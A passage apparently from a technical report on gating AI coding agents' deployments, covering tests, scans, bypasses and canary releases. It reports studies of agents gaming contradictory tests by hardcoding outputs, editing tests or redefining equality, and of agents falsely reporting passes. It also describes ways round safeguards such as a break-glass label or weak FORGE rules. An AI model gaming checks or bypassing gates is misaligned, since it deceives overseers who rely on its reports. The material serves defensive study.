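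The paper's accompanying software is a proof of concept. Salfeld-Nebgen works through examples from software deployment and medical prescribing but reports no trial in a company's pipeline, so there is no evidence yet about how many bad changes the design would stop or how much it would slow down good ones. The individual techniques are well established, so a company could plausibly build it. The harder problem is deciding which actions the design should cover and what evidence to require for each, which Salfeld-Nebgen leaves to human judgement.

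### How much protection do several gates add?

The benefit of requiring three kinds of evidence instead of one depends on whether the checks miss the same bad changes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bad changes, tests miss 30%, the scan misses 40% and the reviewer misses 50%.

If the failures are independent, a change that gets past the tests is no more likely than any other to get past the scan. The share that gets past all three is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%. If the failures overlap completely, the scan and the reviewer also miss every change that the tests miss, so 30% get through and the last two checks add nothing.

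Reality is probably somewhere between the two. Suppose 200 of the changes have a fault that none of the checks can detect, perhaps because the original request was mistaken, and the checks fail independently on the other 800. Each check misses the same share of the total as before.

| Bad changes remaining | Independent failures | 200 changes that no check can catch | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
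| After the tests | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| After the scan | 120 | 225 | 300 |
| After the reviewer | 60 | 209 | 300 |

A fourth check that caught half of the remaining detectable faults would reduce the first column from 60 to 30, but the middle column only from 209 to about 205. A team in the middle column's position would gain more from a different kind of check than from another of the same kind. Checks that specialise in different faults can do better than the 6% for independent checks, and could in principle stop every fault.

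Agents can make overlap more likely. An agent that writes both the code and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into both. A reviewer who sees that the tests passed may read the code less carefully. A second AI model doing the review may miss the same problems as the first. Koch ranks reviews by independence, from an agent checking its own work up to a qualified person or team outside the project. A fresh AI session can reduce the bias towards confirming earlier work, but Koch does not count it as independent authority merely because it uses another prompt or model.

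Average rates can also hide a weakness against one kind of change. Of these three checks, only the reviewer has a real chance of catching the renamed database, so about half of such changes will get through if reviewers miss them half the time.

The calculation also assumes that every change goes through the gates. If 50 of the 1,000 bad changes bypass them, the number that reach production rises from 60 to about 107, even with independent checks. Every way round the gates, including those that a team provides on purpose, therefore needs as much attention as the gates themselves.

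### Emergency bypass

Teams keep an emergency bypass because a gate can block repairs as well as mistakes. If the payments service and the scanner are both down, a gate that fails closed will keep the fix out of production. Engineers often call using the bypass "breaking glass", after the glass over a fire alarm.

On GitHub, an administrator can override an environment's rules while a deployment job is waiting. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the administrator selects the environments, enters a comment explaining the reason and clicks a button labelled "I understand the consequences, start deploying". The administrator cannot do this if the team has disabled bypasses for that environment. Disabling bypasses stops an agent with an administrator's account from overriding the rules, provided that the account cannot also change the setting. It also slows the response in a real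 emergency.

Google Cloud's Binary Authorization service blocks container images that do not meet a company's policy, but an engineer can bypass it at the cluster. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that the engineer does this by adding a break-glass label to the file that describes the containers to run. The service records each use of the label in the audit log, even if the image would have passed, and a team can set up an alert.

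An agent could misuse this bypass fairly easily, because coding agents routinely edit files of that kind and Google Cloud's instructions don't involve a second person. An agent trying to get past an error message might find the label in the documentation and add it. The log would record the bypass, but only after the image had been allowed in. A team can reduce the risk by having the pipeline reject the label in any change from an agent and by not giving the agent direct access to the cluster.

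A record of a bypass may not reliably explain it. In Kubernetes, a user can add a ticket number to an emergency request to explain it, but Kubernetes does not check that the ticket exists. Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* shows that Google's log also has separate entries for images that ran without passing the policy for other reasons. A search for break-glass events alone will miss the "fail open" entries, for images that ran because the checking service was unavailable, and the "dry run" entries, for images that broke the policy while it was in test mode.

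Koch proposes stricter records, in which each exception comes from an authenticated person, covers a specific change and expires after a set time. The gate should record the result as "waived", never as a pass, so that nobody later mistakes an emergency deployment for one that met the conditions. Some requirements would allow no exceptions, including proof of identity and the link between the evidence and the exact thing being deployed, so the record would show who had approved what even in an emergency.

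Teams can also make emergencies easier to handle without bypassing the gates. Anthropic recommends making rollback a single command that the agent can run, and rehearsing it regularly in staging, more than any other procedure in the pipeline. If a new version of the payments service starts failing, the agent can then restore the old one under an existing approval, so nobody has to force through an untested fix.

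## What do tests show about an agent's change?

Passing tests is usually the first condition a team sets for a gate, and the easiest to automate. A test runs some of the software on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. The common kinds of test overlap because "unit" and "integration" describe how much of the software runs, while "regression" and "security" describe the test's purpose.

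| Kind | What it runs | Example for the payments change |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | One piece of code by itself | The function that adds up a day's payments returns 80 for payments of 50 and 30 |
| Integration test | Several parts together | The new query and the cache return the right total from a test database |
| Regression test | Cases that worked before the change | An old bug in partial refunds has not come back |
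| Security test | Something the system should refuse | One shop asks for another shop's totals and gets an error |

A pass shows only that this version of the code gave the expected results for these inputs in this environment. For a bug fix, a pass means most when two sets of tests agree. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, runs both sets on every patch, according to the research group Epoch AI. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new code, showing that the fix works in the tested cases. "Pass-to-pass" tests should pass on both, to confirm that the patch has not broken anything they cover. The old payments query was slow but correct, so the team has only pass-to-pass tests unless it writes a test for speed. Neither set would detect the renamed production database, because tests normally run on a separate database.

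### When the agent has a hand in the tests

A test is good evidence when someone has worked out the right answer independently of the code. If the agent misreads the request and thinks that refunds don't affect the daily total, it can write a query and a test that both ignore refunds, and the test will pass.

An agent can also present a test as verification when the test's assertion cannot logically fail, such as a check that a total equals itself. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, calls such a test "vacuous" and acknowledges that the agent may have written it by mistake.

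Edits to existing tests are harder to judge. If the company has changed how it rounds fees, the agent has to update the expected values in the tests, but the same edit could hide a rounding bug. A reviewer needs to know the company's current rounding policy to tell which has happened.

Training can make this worse. Developers often train coding models by setting them tasks, running tests on their attempts and reinforcing whatever passed. If a trick passes the tests, training reinforces it just as it would a real solution. Researchers call this kind of trick "reward hacking".

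### How often do agents exploit a bad test?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification and told models to follow the specification, so any pass meant that the agent had violated the specification. With one expected value changed per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on SWE-bench problems, which involve many files, and 2.9% of the time on single-file programming problems.

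Some agents edited the tests, against their instructions. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that detected the test's input and returned the expected answer. A few redefined equality for their results so that every comparison succeeded.

Those models are now old, but Ozer and Nti (2026) tried the same idea on seven newer ones in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, using 20 small Python tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore capitals and punctuation, but one test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model made 120 attempts.

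| Model | Attempts that gamed the test | Of those, reports that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | n/a |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |

As the last column shows, a team that reads its agents' reports would usually learn of the problem from Kimi and never from Gemini. The agent had made the tests pass in these cases, so a report that "all tests pass" was true.

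The instructions partly encouraged this behaviour. The agent was told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti later added a short instruction that the specification took priority and that the agent should leave the bad test failing and explain why. With that instruction, none of the 280 attempts involved gaming. So the high rates look more like a response to conflicting instructions than a fixed habit, although the agents mostly knew what they were doing. In about a third of the gamed attempts, they described the approach in their reasoning as a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

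An agent that never games tests in one set-up may do so in another. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the single-file problems from ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had never gamed a test in Ozer and Nti's study, did so in 39 of 90 tasks with one altered value (43%). Opus 5.5 did so in 5 of 90, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 60. The two studies used different problems and different instructions, so it's hard to say which difference explains the gap. To find out how its own agent behaves, a company would need to plant a few contradictory tests in its own repositories and use its usual prompts.

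All these experiments set traps, but most real tasks don't contain one. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which examined how four coding agents followed a rules file, also checked their work for tampering. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, which was expected because the task asked for new tests. None added a marker to skip a test, and no agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. But one agent reported that its single test passed when its code had failed all three hidden tests.

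### Software that passes and still falls short

Deliberate tricks are probably not the main problem. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 substantial programs, from a data-format parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while held-out tests combined those features to match the real-world use described in the specification. Every model came close to full marks on the visible tests, so the researchers measured the difference between the visible and held-out scores.

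In one run, OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. Instead, it ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the run had produced a real compiler, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The search program that managed the attempts kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. A pipeline that lets an agent try repeatedly and accepts whichever version passes the most tests would also keep the lookup table over the real compiler.

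Such exploits were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping records couldn't find columns that its code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between the two scores as reward hacking, which seems too broad for a program like that, but a customer would encounter the fault either way. The worst gaps grew with program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A small edit like the payments query is less exposed to such faults than a rewrite of the whole service.

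Maintainers may also reject code that works. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR scaled the AI results to that baseline. After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

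Some rejected patches had poor style, some broke other code and some did not fix the problem. Human contributors can normally respond to comments on a patch, but the agents had a single attempt and could not. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR expects that better prompting would resolve many of the complaints.

Newer models score higher on tests of their code changes, but the tests are also getting harder. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the coding-agent company Cognition built with open-source maintainers. It grades whether a patch works, stays within its task and follows the project's conventions, among other things. A patch that fails any requirement the maintainers consider essential scores zero. In June 2026 the best model scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) reports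 that by October Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revised version of the benchmark and 45.5% on a new, harder one, where GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These are weighted scores, not the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge.

A patch can fail this standard and still be safe to run. In one example from Lu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 printed a long warning in a way that produced exactly the right output but could break if someone later changed the warning function. A payments company would want to know about that before merging the patch, but it's a different kind of problem from code that calculates a wrong total.

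### Making a pass mean more

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what to do when a test looks wrong. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests on one set of SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. This instruction is worth including, but nothing enforces it, as with Lemkin's code freeze.

The pipeline can restore the original test files before it runs them, so that the agent's edits to them have no effect. This stops the crudest form of gaming. It would not have stopped any of GPT-5.6's 103 gamed attempts in the study by Ozer and Nti, because none involved editing the test file.

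**Tests the agent cannot see.** Hiding the tests reduced successful gaming almost to zero in ImpossibleBench, since an agent can't fit its code to an answer it doesn't know. It also made the agents worse at legitimate tasks, because they lost information about what the code should do. A team can reduce gaming and still keep some of that information available by giving the agent ordinary tests and keeping a second set in a repository it cannot read. For the payments query, the second set might be a month of old transactions with totals that the finance department has checked.

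The pipeline should reveal little when a hidden test fails. If it returns the input and the expected total each time, an agent with enough attempts can learn the hidden answers. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents resubmit after feedback raised the average legitimate pass rate from 80% to 83%, but also raised gaming from 33% to 38%.

**Alerts on changes to tests.** An alert on every edited test file would have gone off in 88% of the steps in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, so people would soon ignore it. Alerting on deleted assertions and newly skipped tests makes more sense. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, also counts changes to expected outputs, saved snapshots and fixtures (prepared test data) as tampering with the standard of correctness. *FrogNano* adds the configuration files that control which tests run to the list. Any of these edits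 may be legitimate, so an alert should send the change to someone who knows what the software is supposed to do, rather than block it automatically.

FrontierCode runs an agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail. This exposes vacuous tests, which pass on any code. The method suits bug fixes and new features, but not the change to the payments query, because a good test of the daily total should pass on both the slow query and the fast one.

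Mutation testing works for the payments query. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes it as injecting small faults into a program and measuring how many of them the tests detect. Each faulty copy is a "mutant", and the share detected is the mutation score.

Suppose the query should add up settled payments and subtract refunds. The agent writes test A, which has settled payments of 50 and 30 and expects a total of 80. A colleague adds test B, which has the same two payments plus a pending payment of 5 and a refund of 10, and expects 70. A mutation tool then makes three faulty versions of the query.

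| Version of the query | Result in test A | Result in test B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80, passes | 70, passes |
| Adds refunds instead of subtracting them | 80, passes | 90, fails |
| Counts pending payments | 80, passes | 75, fails |
| Counts only the largest payment | 50, fails | 40, fails |

Test A runs the whole query and passes on the correct version, but it detects only one of the three mutants. Test B detects all three. A gate could require a minimum mutation score for the code an agent has changed. This is harder to satisfy with empty tests than a code coverage requirement.

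Mutation testing takes a lot of computing, because the tool reruns the tests for every mutant. It also can't detect a misunderstanding shared by the code and its tests. If an agent writes both a query and its tests on the wrong assumption that refunds don't count, the tests can still get a perfect mutation score.

Adding more tests does not always help either. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to meet more requirements in tightly connected code. Extra tests seem to help an agent that can do the work but lacks feedback, but not one that finds the work too hard.

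### Unreliable tests and a third verdict

A test can be so strict that it fails a correct change. OpenAI, discussing flaws in coding benchmarks, notes that this can happen with tests from real projects, because developers wrote them to validate one particular solution. A gate that requires such a test to pass can block correct work, and it gives the agent a reason to imitate the expected answer.

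Other tests are "flaky", meaning that their results can change between runs of the same code, for example because two processes finish in a different order. Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects to flakiness. Teams often rerun a failed test and accept any pass, which is risky if the fault is intermittent. If the new cache returned an old total half the time, a test that gets three attempts would pass at least once in 87.5% of cases (1 − 0.5³), so the gate would usually let the fault through.

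Bhardwaj proposes adding "inconclusive" to the usual pass and fail verdicts when testing agents themselves, because their behaviour varies from run to run. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs, so a handful of runs is often too few for a pass or fail verdict. A deployment gate can similarly have three outcomes, which are to deploy a change, block it or refer it to a person.

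The gate could deploy the payments change if every reliable test passes and no alert has gone off, and block it if a reliable test fails repeatedly. It could refer the change to a person if a test gives different results on the same code, if the agent has altered an expected total, or if the agent reports that a test contradicts the request. Referral would give the agent an acceptable alternative to gaming a test it cannot honestly pass.

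The team has to make sure that its tools block a change when a test result is inconclusive. On GitHub, a pipeline that reports such a result as "neutral" would let the change merge.

### Gradual release as a test in production

Some faults appear only with real traffic. A gradual release, often called a canary release, effectively tests for these by sending a small share of real customers' requests to the new version. The team watches for trouble, then either expands the release or rolls it back.

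A short trial provides less evidence than teams may expect. Suppose the new payments service receives 100 requests a minute for 30 minutes, or 3,000 requests. The team should expect about 3 errors if the service fails on 0.1% of requests, as the old version does, and about 9 if it fails on 0.3%. But the actual counts vary by chance, so either failure rate could produce the same count. The table shows how often each rollback rule would lead to the wrong decision, assuming that errors occur independently.

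| Roll back at | Chance of rolling back a version as good as the old one (0.1%) | Chance of keeping the worse version (0.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more errors | 8% | 12% |
| 7 or more errors | 3% | 21% |
| 9 or more errors | 0.4% | 46% |

In practice the evidence is even weaker, because the team may not know the old version's exact error rate and may have to estimate it from another 3,000 requests which that version handles at the same time. If both versions were equally good and produced 12 errors between them, the new one would still produce 9 or more of them about 7% of the time. Errors also cluster, so one customer's app that keeps retrying a failed request could produce all 9.

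Running the trial for two hours would raise the expected error counts to 12 and 36. A rule to roll back at 22 errors would then remove a sound version less than 1% of the time and keep a faulty one less than 1% of the time, but a version that might be faulty would have handled 12,000 requests. A fixed threshold can also be too high. The 1% limit in Anthropic's insurer example would allow 30 errors in the half-hour trial, so a version that failed on 0.3% of requests would almost certainly stay in use.

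Error counts also don't include wrong answers. If the new query leaves out refunds, it returns a wrong total quickly and without an error. For a query that only reads data, a team can run the old and new versions on the same requests and compare the totals, while showing customers only the old result. A single difference may be enough to reveal the fault.

Rollback can't bring back deleted data, because the old artefact it reinstalls contains no copy of the payments database. If the rename deletes the database at 3 p.m. and the last backup was made at midnight, restoring the backup loses 15 hours of payments unless the company has recorded them elsewhere. Rolling back the code could also add a second fault, because the old version would try to connect to the database under its old name.

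A gradual release doesn't protect a service's data. The old and new versions normally share one database, so deleting it affects every customer at once. If the new version writes wrong amounts during the release, those records remain after a rollback until someone corrects them.

### How agents' code fares after the merge

*Not All Agents Are Equal* provides the best direct evidence of what happens to changes after they are merged. It followed merged changes for 90 days and found a revert rate of 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, Cognition's agent. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it.

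The study also counted later commits to the file that each change had edited most. Claude Code's changes had by far the fewest relative to their length, with a median of 0.5 per 100 changed lines against 5.3 for people's changes. Much of that advantage probably comes from dividing by length, because Claude Code's typical change was 495 lines long and a person's was 52. The difference in the raw number of later commits was negligible.

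These figures don't show that Codex writes safer code than people do, because users choose which tasks to give an agent and may give Codex the simpler ones. The study identified reverts from the wording of commit messages, so it missed any faulty code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert. It also can't show whether a change caused trouble in production, since teams revert code for other reasons and fix many faults without a revert.

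Change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a production problem the team then has to fix, comes closer to answering that question. DX, which sells engineering analytics, reports in its *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* for 2026 that the rate has become more volatile. Many organisations now move about 3 percentage points either way, against an industry benchmark of 4%. For a company at the benchmark, that would mean as few as 1 failed deployment in 100 or as many as 7. DX thinks AI has amplified this volatility but did not create it.

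Other industry data is worse. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, which summarises the company's 2026 report on 22,000 developers, reports that production incidents per change request rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier level. This figure divides total incidents by total change requests, so it doesn't mean that each change is 3.4 times as likely to cause an incident. One change can cause several incidents, and a company that starts recording small faults will appear to have more incidents. Faros also sells tools for managing AI in engineering, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

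The direction agrees with research by DORA, Google's long-running programme on software delivery, which found that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability (summarised by Harvey, 2025, in *DORA 2025*). DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a global survey from June and July 2025, when agents were much weaker, and concludes that AI magnifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. The company that He and colleagues studied, where reverts stayed flat while output doubled, may be one of the stronger organisations.

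None of these industry figures separates changes written by agents from changes people wrote with AI help, or shows which tests each change passed. A company can collect this information itself by labelling every deployment with its author and test results, and recording which deployment caused each incident. At a 4% failure rate, though, 100 agent deployments would produce only about four failures, so the company would need many months to learn whether a stricter test gate had changed the rate.

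## What do vulnerability scans catch and miss?

Vulnerability scans look for flaws that could give an attacker a way in, including flaws that tests don't cover. Pipelines commonly run five kinds of scan. Each examines different material, so a clean result from one is no evidence about the problems the others look for.

### How each scan works

**Static analysis** examines source code without running it. Simple rules match patterns, such as a call to an outdated encryption function. More elaborate rules treat user input as untrusted, trace it through the program, and raise an alarm if it reaches a sensitive operation without a safety step. Suppose the agent's new payments query pastes a shop's name from a web request into its database command. An attacker could replace the name with a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, and the database would run it. Tracing rules look for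 this flaw, called SQL injection.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) notes that static analysis takes few resources to run, gives the same result every time and covers paths through the code that no test runs. However, it finds only the problems its rules describe. If the new query lets any shop see any other shop's totals, it is missing a permission check. No general rule covers that, because the right check depends on who is supposed to see what.

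Scanners miss almost all flaws of some kinds. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove 90 flaws in AI-written code, then ran standard scanners on the same code. The scanners flagged only 2 of the 90, both times because of a different function in the same code. One kind of flaw occurs when a program multiplies a number of records by their size and the result is too large for the variable, which ends up holding a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Finding such an overflow takes arithmetic on actual values, which tracing rules don't do. The miss rate for a typical web service is probably much lower, because the flaws in this test were ones that suited a solver.

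**Dependency checks** list every package and version that a build will pull in, including those that other packages need, and look each one up in databases of disclosed vulnerabilities. If the agent chose version 2.3 of the caching package and a database lists a flaw in everything before 2.5, the check flags it. Many tools don't establish whether the payments service ever calls the flawed function. No dependency check can find a flaw that nobody has disclosed, and a new malicious package will pass until someone reports it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* cites research showing that models can recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of those names and publish hostile code under it.

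**Secret detection** searches files, and often the Git history, for passwords and keys. It flags strings that match known key formats or look too random to be ordinary text. It would probably catch a cloud key that the agent pasted into a settings file, but not a database password like "payments2026". The scan should run before the agent pushes its branch. Once a key has been pushed, deleting it in a later commit leaves it in the history, so the company has to revoke it.

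**Image scans** unpack a container image and list the software inside, including operating system packages that aren't in the company's repository. The payments image might contain an old encryption library that the agent never touched. These scans use the same kind of database as dependency checks and have the same limits. They can also miss a program that someone copied into the image without a package manager. Each result applies to one digest, so a rebuilt image needs a new scan.

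**Tests of the running application** send hostile requests to a test copy and look for effects. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) used such tests in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. To check whether an attacker could make an application read files outside its own folder, they sent a fixed set of file paths in several encodings. They counted an attack as successful only if the application read a marker file they had planted or wrote something outside the folder. These tests can prove that a flaw exists but can't rule one out, because inputs they didn't try might work. A scanner also can't attack a page it never reaches. The payments team would have to give it accounts at two shops before it could discover that one shop can read the other's totals.

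Static and run-time checks can give opposite impressions of the same code. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared C++ programs written by people with programs from three families of open-weight models. Run-time checks reported memory errors and similar faults 3.6 times as often in the AI-written programs as in the human ones. One static tool flagged the two groups about equally often, and another flagged 59% of the human programs but only 28% to 34% of the AI-written ones. A team that relied on the second tool would have concluded the models wrote safer code. The models answered a single prompt rather than working as agents, so the ratio may not hold for current agents.

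None of the five scans is likely to flag the renamed database. Separate scanners exist for infrastructure files, but they mostly check for insecure settings, not renames.

### Why most alarms can be false

In a hypothetical company, 50 of 1,000 changes contain a security flaw. A scan catches 60% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
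| Flawed changes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Clean changes | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 alarms (24%) are real. Clean changes outnumber flawed ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate on the clean ones produces most of the alarms. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were flawed, the same scan would give 120 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 60% would be real.

The scan is still useful. It more than halves the company's risk, from 5% of all changes being flawed to 2.3% of those that pass (20 of 875), but someone has to look into 125 alarms.

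In tests, scanners can do worse than this one. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two widely used static tools with reviewers' labels on 1,080 samples of code from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. CodeQL caught 34% of the flawed samples, and 67% of its alarms were real. Semgrep caught 54%, and 52% of its alarms were real. The shares of real alarms were this high mainly because 39% of the samples were flawed. The next table applies the results to the hypothetical company, where 5% are flawed.

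| Rule for raising an alarm | Flawed changes caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 clean changes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags the change | 17 | about 100 | 14% |
| Semgrep flags the change | 27 | about 300 | 8% |
| Both flag it | 15 | about 60 | 21% |
| Either flags it | 29 | about 350 | 8% |

Adding CodeQL to Semgrep catches only two more flawed changes, because CodeQL mostly finds flaws that Semgrep also finds. *SecDrift* (2026) shows even greater overlap on another set of AI-written code. Semgrep flagged 363 of the 515 samples that a tool called Bandit flagged, and none that Bandit missed.

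The conversion assumes that the tools make errors at the same rates on ordinary changes as they did in the study. They probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary changes, since each task in the study invited a particular weakness and most everyday changes don't. A company can measure its own rates by having someone check a random sample of flagged and unflagged changes.

Because agents make more changes, they also trigger more false alarms, and reviewers may start dismissing alarms out of habit. Handing the alarms back to the agent saves time, but *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* warns that static analysis can reward a superficial rewrite that silences the alarm and leaves the flaw exploitable. If an agent clears an SQL injection alarm on the payments query, the pipeline should also run the query with a malicious shop name to confirm the repair.

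### Which findings should block a change?

The false alarms make it impractical for most teams to block every flagged change. They usually set a threshold based on one or more of the following.

**Severity.** The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counted as critical. A gate might block critical and high-severity findings and only record the rest. The published score usually doesn't account for the system in which the flaw is found. A flaw rated 9.2 matters more in a public payments page than in a reporting tool on a closed network, and a flaw rated 5 can be serious if it exposes card numbers.

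A team can give priority to flaws that attackers already use or could reach in its own service. This filters out many low-priority findings, but the judgement can go out of date. PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, is a recent example. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif built working exploits with help from AI. A team that dismisses a finding as unexploitable should therefore review it after a set period, probably a shorter one than it would have chosen two years ago.

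The pipeline scans the code before and after a change and blocks the change only if it adds new alarms. Without this rule, the first scan of an old repository might produce hundreds of alarms and stop every change, including the payments query. But the rule also leaves old flaws in place until someone takes responsibility for them. It works better for code than for dependencies, because a vulnerability database can list a new flaw today in a package that the company installed last year.

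**Exceptions.** A company sometimes has good reason to release a change that breaks the rule. For example, the caching package might have a high-severity flaw in a feature that the payments service doesn't use, with a fix due in a month. An exception should record the finding, the exact package version, the reason, a named owner and an expiry date. In this case, the head of payments might own the exception until 15 January, after which the gate blocks the package again. The gate should warn the owner a week or two before the exception expires, because otherwise it may expire on the day someone needs to release an urgent repair.

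Many scanners read their exceptions from a file in the repository or a comment beside the code. An agent that can edit the code can therefore exempt its own work, perhaps because it judges the alarm to be false. The exceptions belong somewhere the agent cannot write to.

### Old flaws as templates for new ones

In a November 2026 study, Sun and colleagues found that agents copy the flaws that a "new findings only" rule leaves in place.

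The researchers took 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where the code had once contained a memory flaw. They removed the code and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the flaw. Each project had similar code elsewhere, which they prepared in two versions, one with the relevant safety check and one without, keeping the rest of the task the same. They then built the project and ran an input known to trigger the original flaw.

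All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code lacked the check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a secure result in 91% of attempts when the check was present and 42% when it was missing. Across the five agents, the gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4.

A second experiment used 96 tasks in which three of the agents built a new web application in a folder beside finished ones they did not need. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The payments query is probably closer to the first experiment, because an agent adding a query to an existing service has good reason to look at the other queries. But the researchers chose places with similar code nearby for that experiment, so the average edit should show a smaller effect.

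Only some instructions helped, and only partly. Telling agents to follow the project's style, a common request, widened the gap in the C and C++ projects to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or asking them to follow good security practice, still left gaps of 11 to 32 points.

A scanner offers limited protection here because, if it has no rule for the original flaw, it will usually miss every copy too. Fixing the original flaw helps more, since it also removes the example being copied.

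In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (April 2026), Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues started with 33,596 change requests that five agents had made to real projects, in data up to August 2025. They used keywords and then an AI model to pick out 675 that concerned security. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change and kept only the new findings. Of the 675 requests, 104 (15.4%) added at least one new finding, with 853 in all.

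Reviewers' decisions were barely related to these alarms. The study's breakdown by agent implies that 51 of the 354 merged requests had a new finding (14%), compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). Reviewers may never have run a scanner, or they may have judged the alarms false. Rabbi and colleagues call the findings vulnerabilities, but they did not report checking them by hand, and Firouzi and Ghafari found that about half of Semgrep's alarms in their own study were false.

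Counting findings can also mislead. Inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can use to severely slow a service, made up 36% of the total. However, 289 of those 306 findings came from Copilot requests that the projects had rejected, so they are weak evidence of a general habit among agents. The study has no comparison group of human changes, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

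### A scan counts only if it follows the edit

If an agent edits code after it has passed a scan, a gate that checks only whether a scan has passed would let the new edit through. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FORGE, which uses a policy engine to check an agent's actions before they take effect. FORGE keeps a graph of the agent's messages, commands and results, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Under FORGE, a scan covers an edit only if the graph leads back from the scan to that edit.

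In their demonstration, a coding agent works in the VS Code editor and may not push code to the shared repository until every edit has a later passing result from a static scan and a secret scan. Changes to the list of dependencies need a dependency check as well. The case runs as follows:

1. A user asks for a search feature. The agent writes one with an SQL injection flaw, and the unit tests pass because none of them tries an attack.
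2. The agent tries to push. FORGE finds an edit with no static scan after it, blocks the command and returns a message explaining what is missing.
3. The agent runs the scan, which reports the flaw.
4. The agent rewrites the query. The rewrite is a new edit, so it needs a new scan, which passes. The secret scan passes too.
5. The agent pushes again, and FORGE allows it.

A second rule blocks further edits once the agent has more than 1,000 lines of unscanned changes. This lets the agent catch a mistake before building much on top of it, but doesn't make the final push any safer.

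As published, the static-scan rule accepts any result that contains the letters "PASS", so a failed report that mentions a variable called PASSWORD would satisfy it. The rule also does not check which files the scan covered. FORGE detects a push by the text of the command, so a script that pushes under another name could get round the rule unless the team had covered that route as well. FORGE's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every route by which code can leave.

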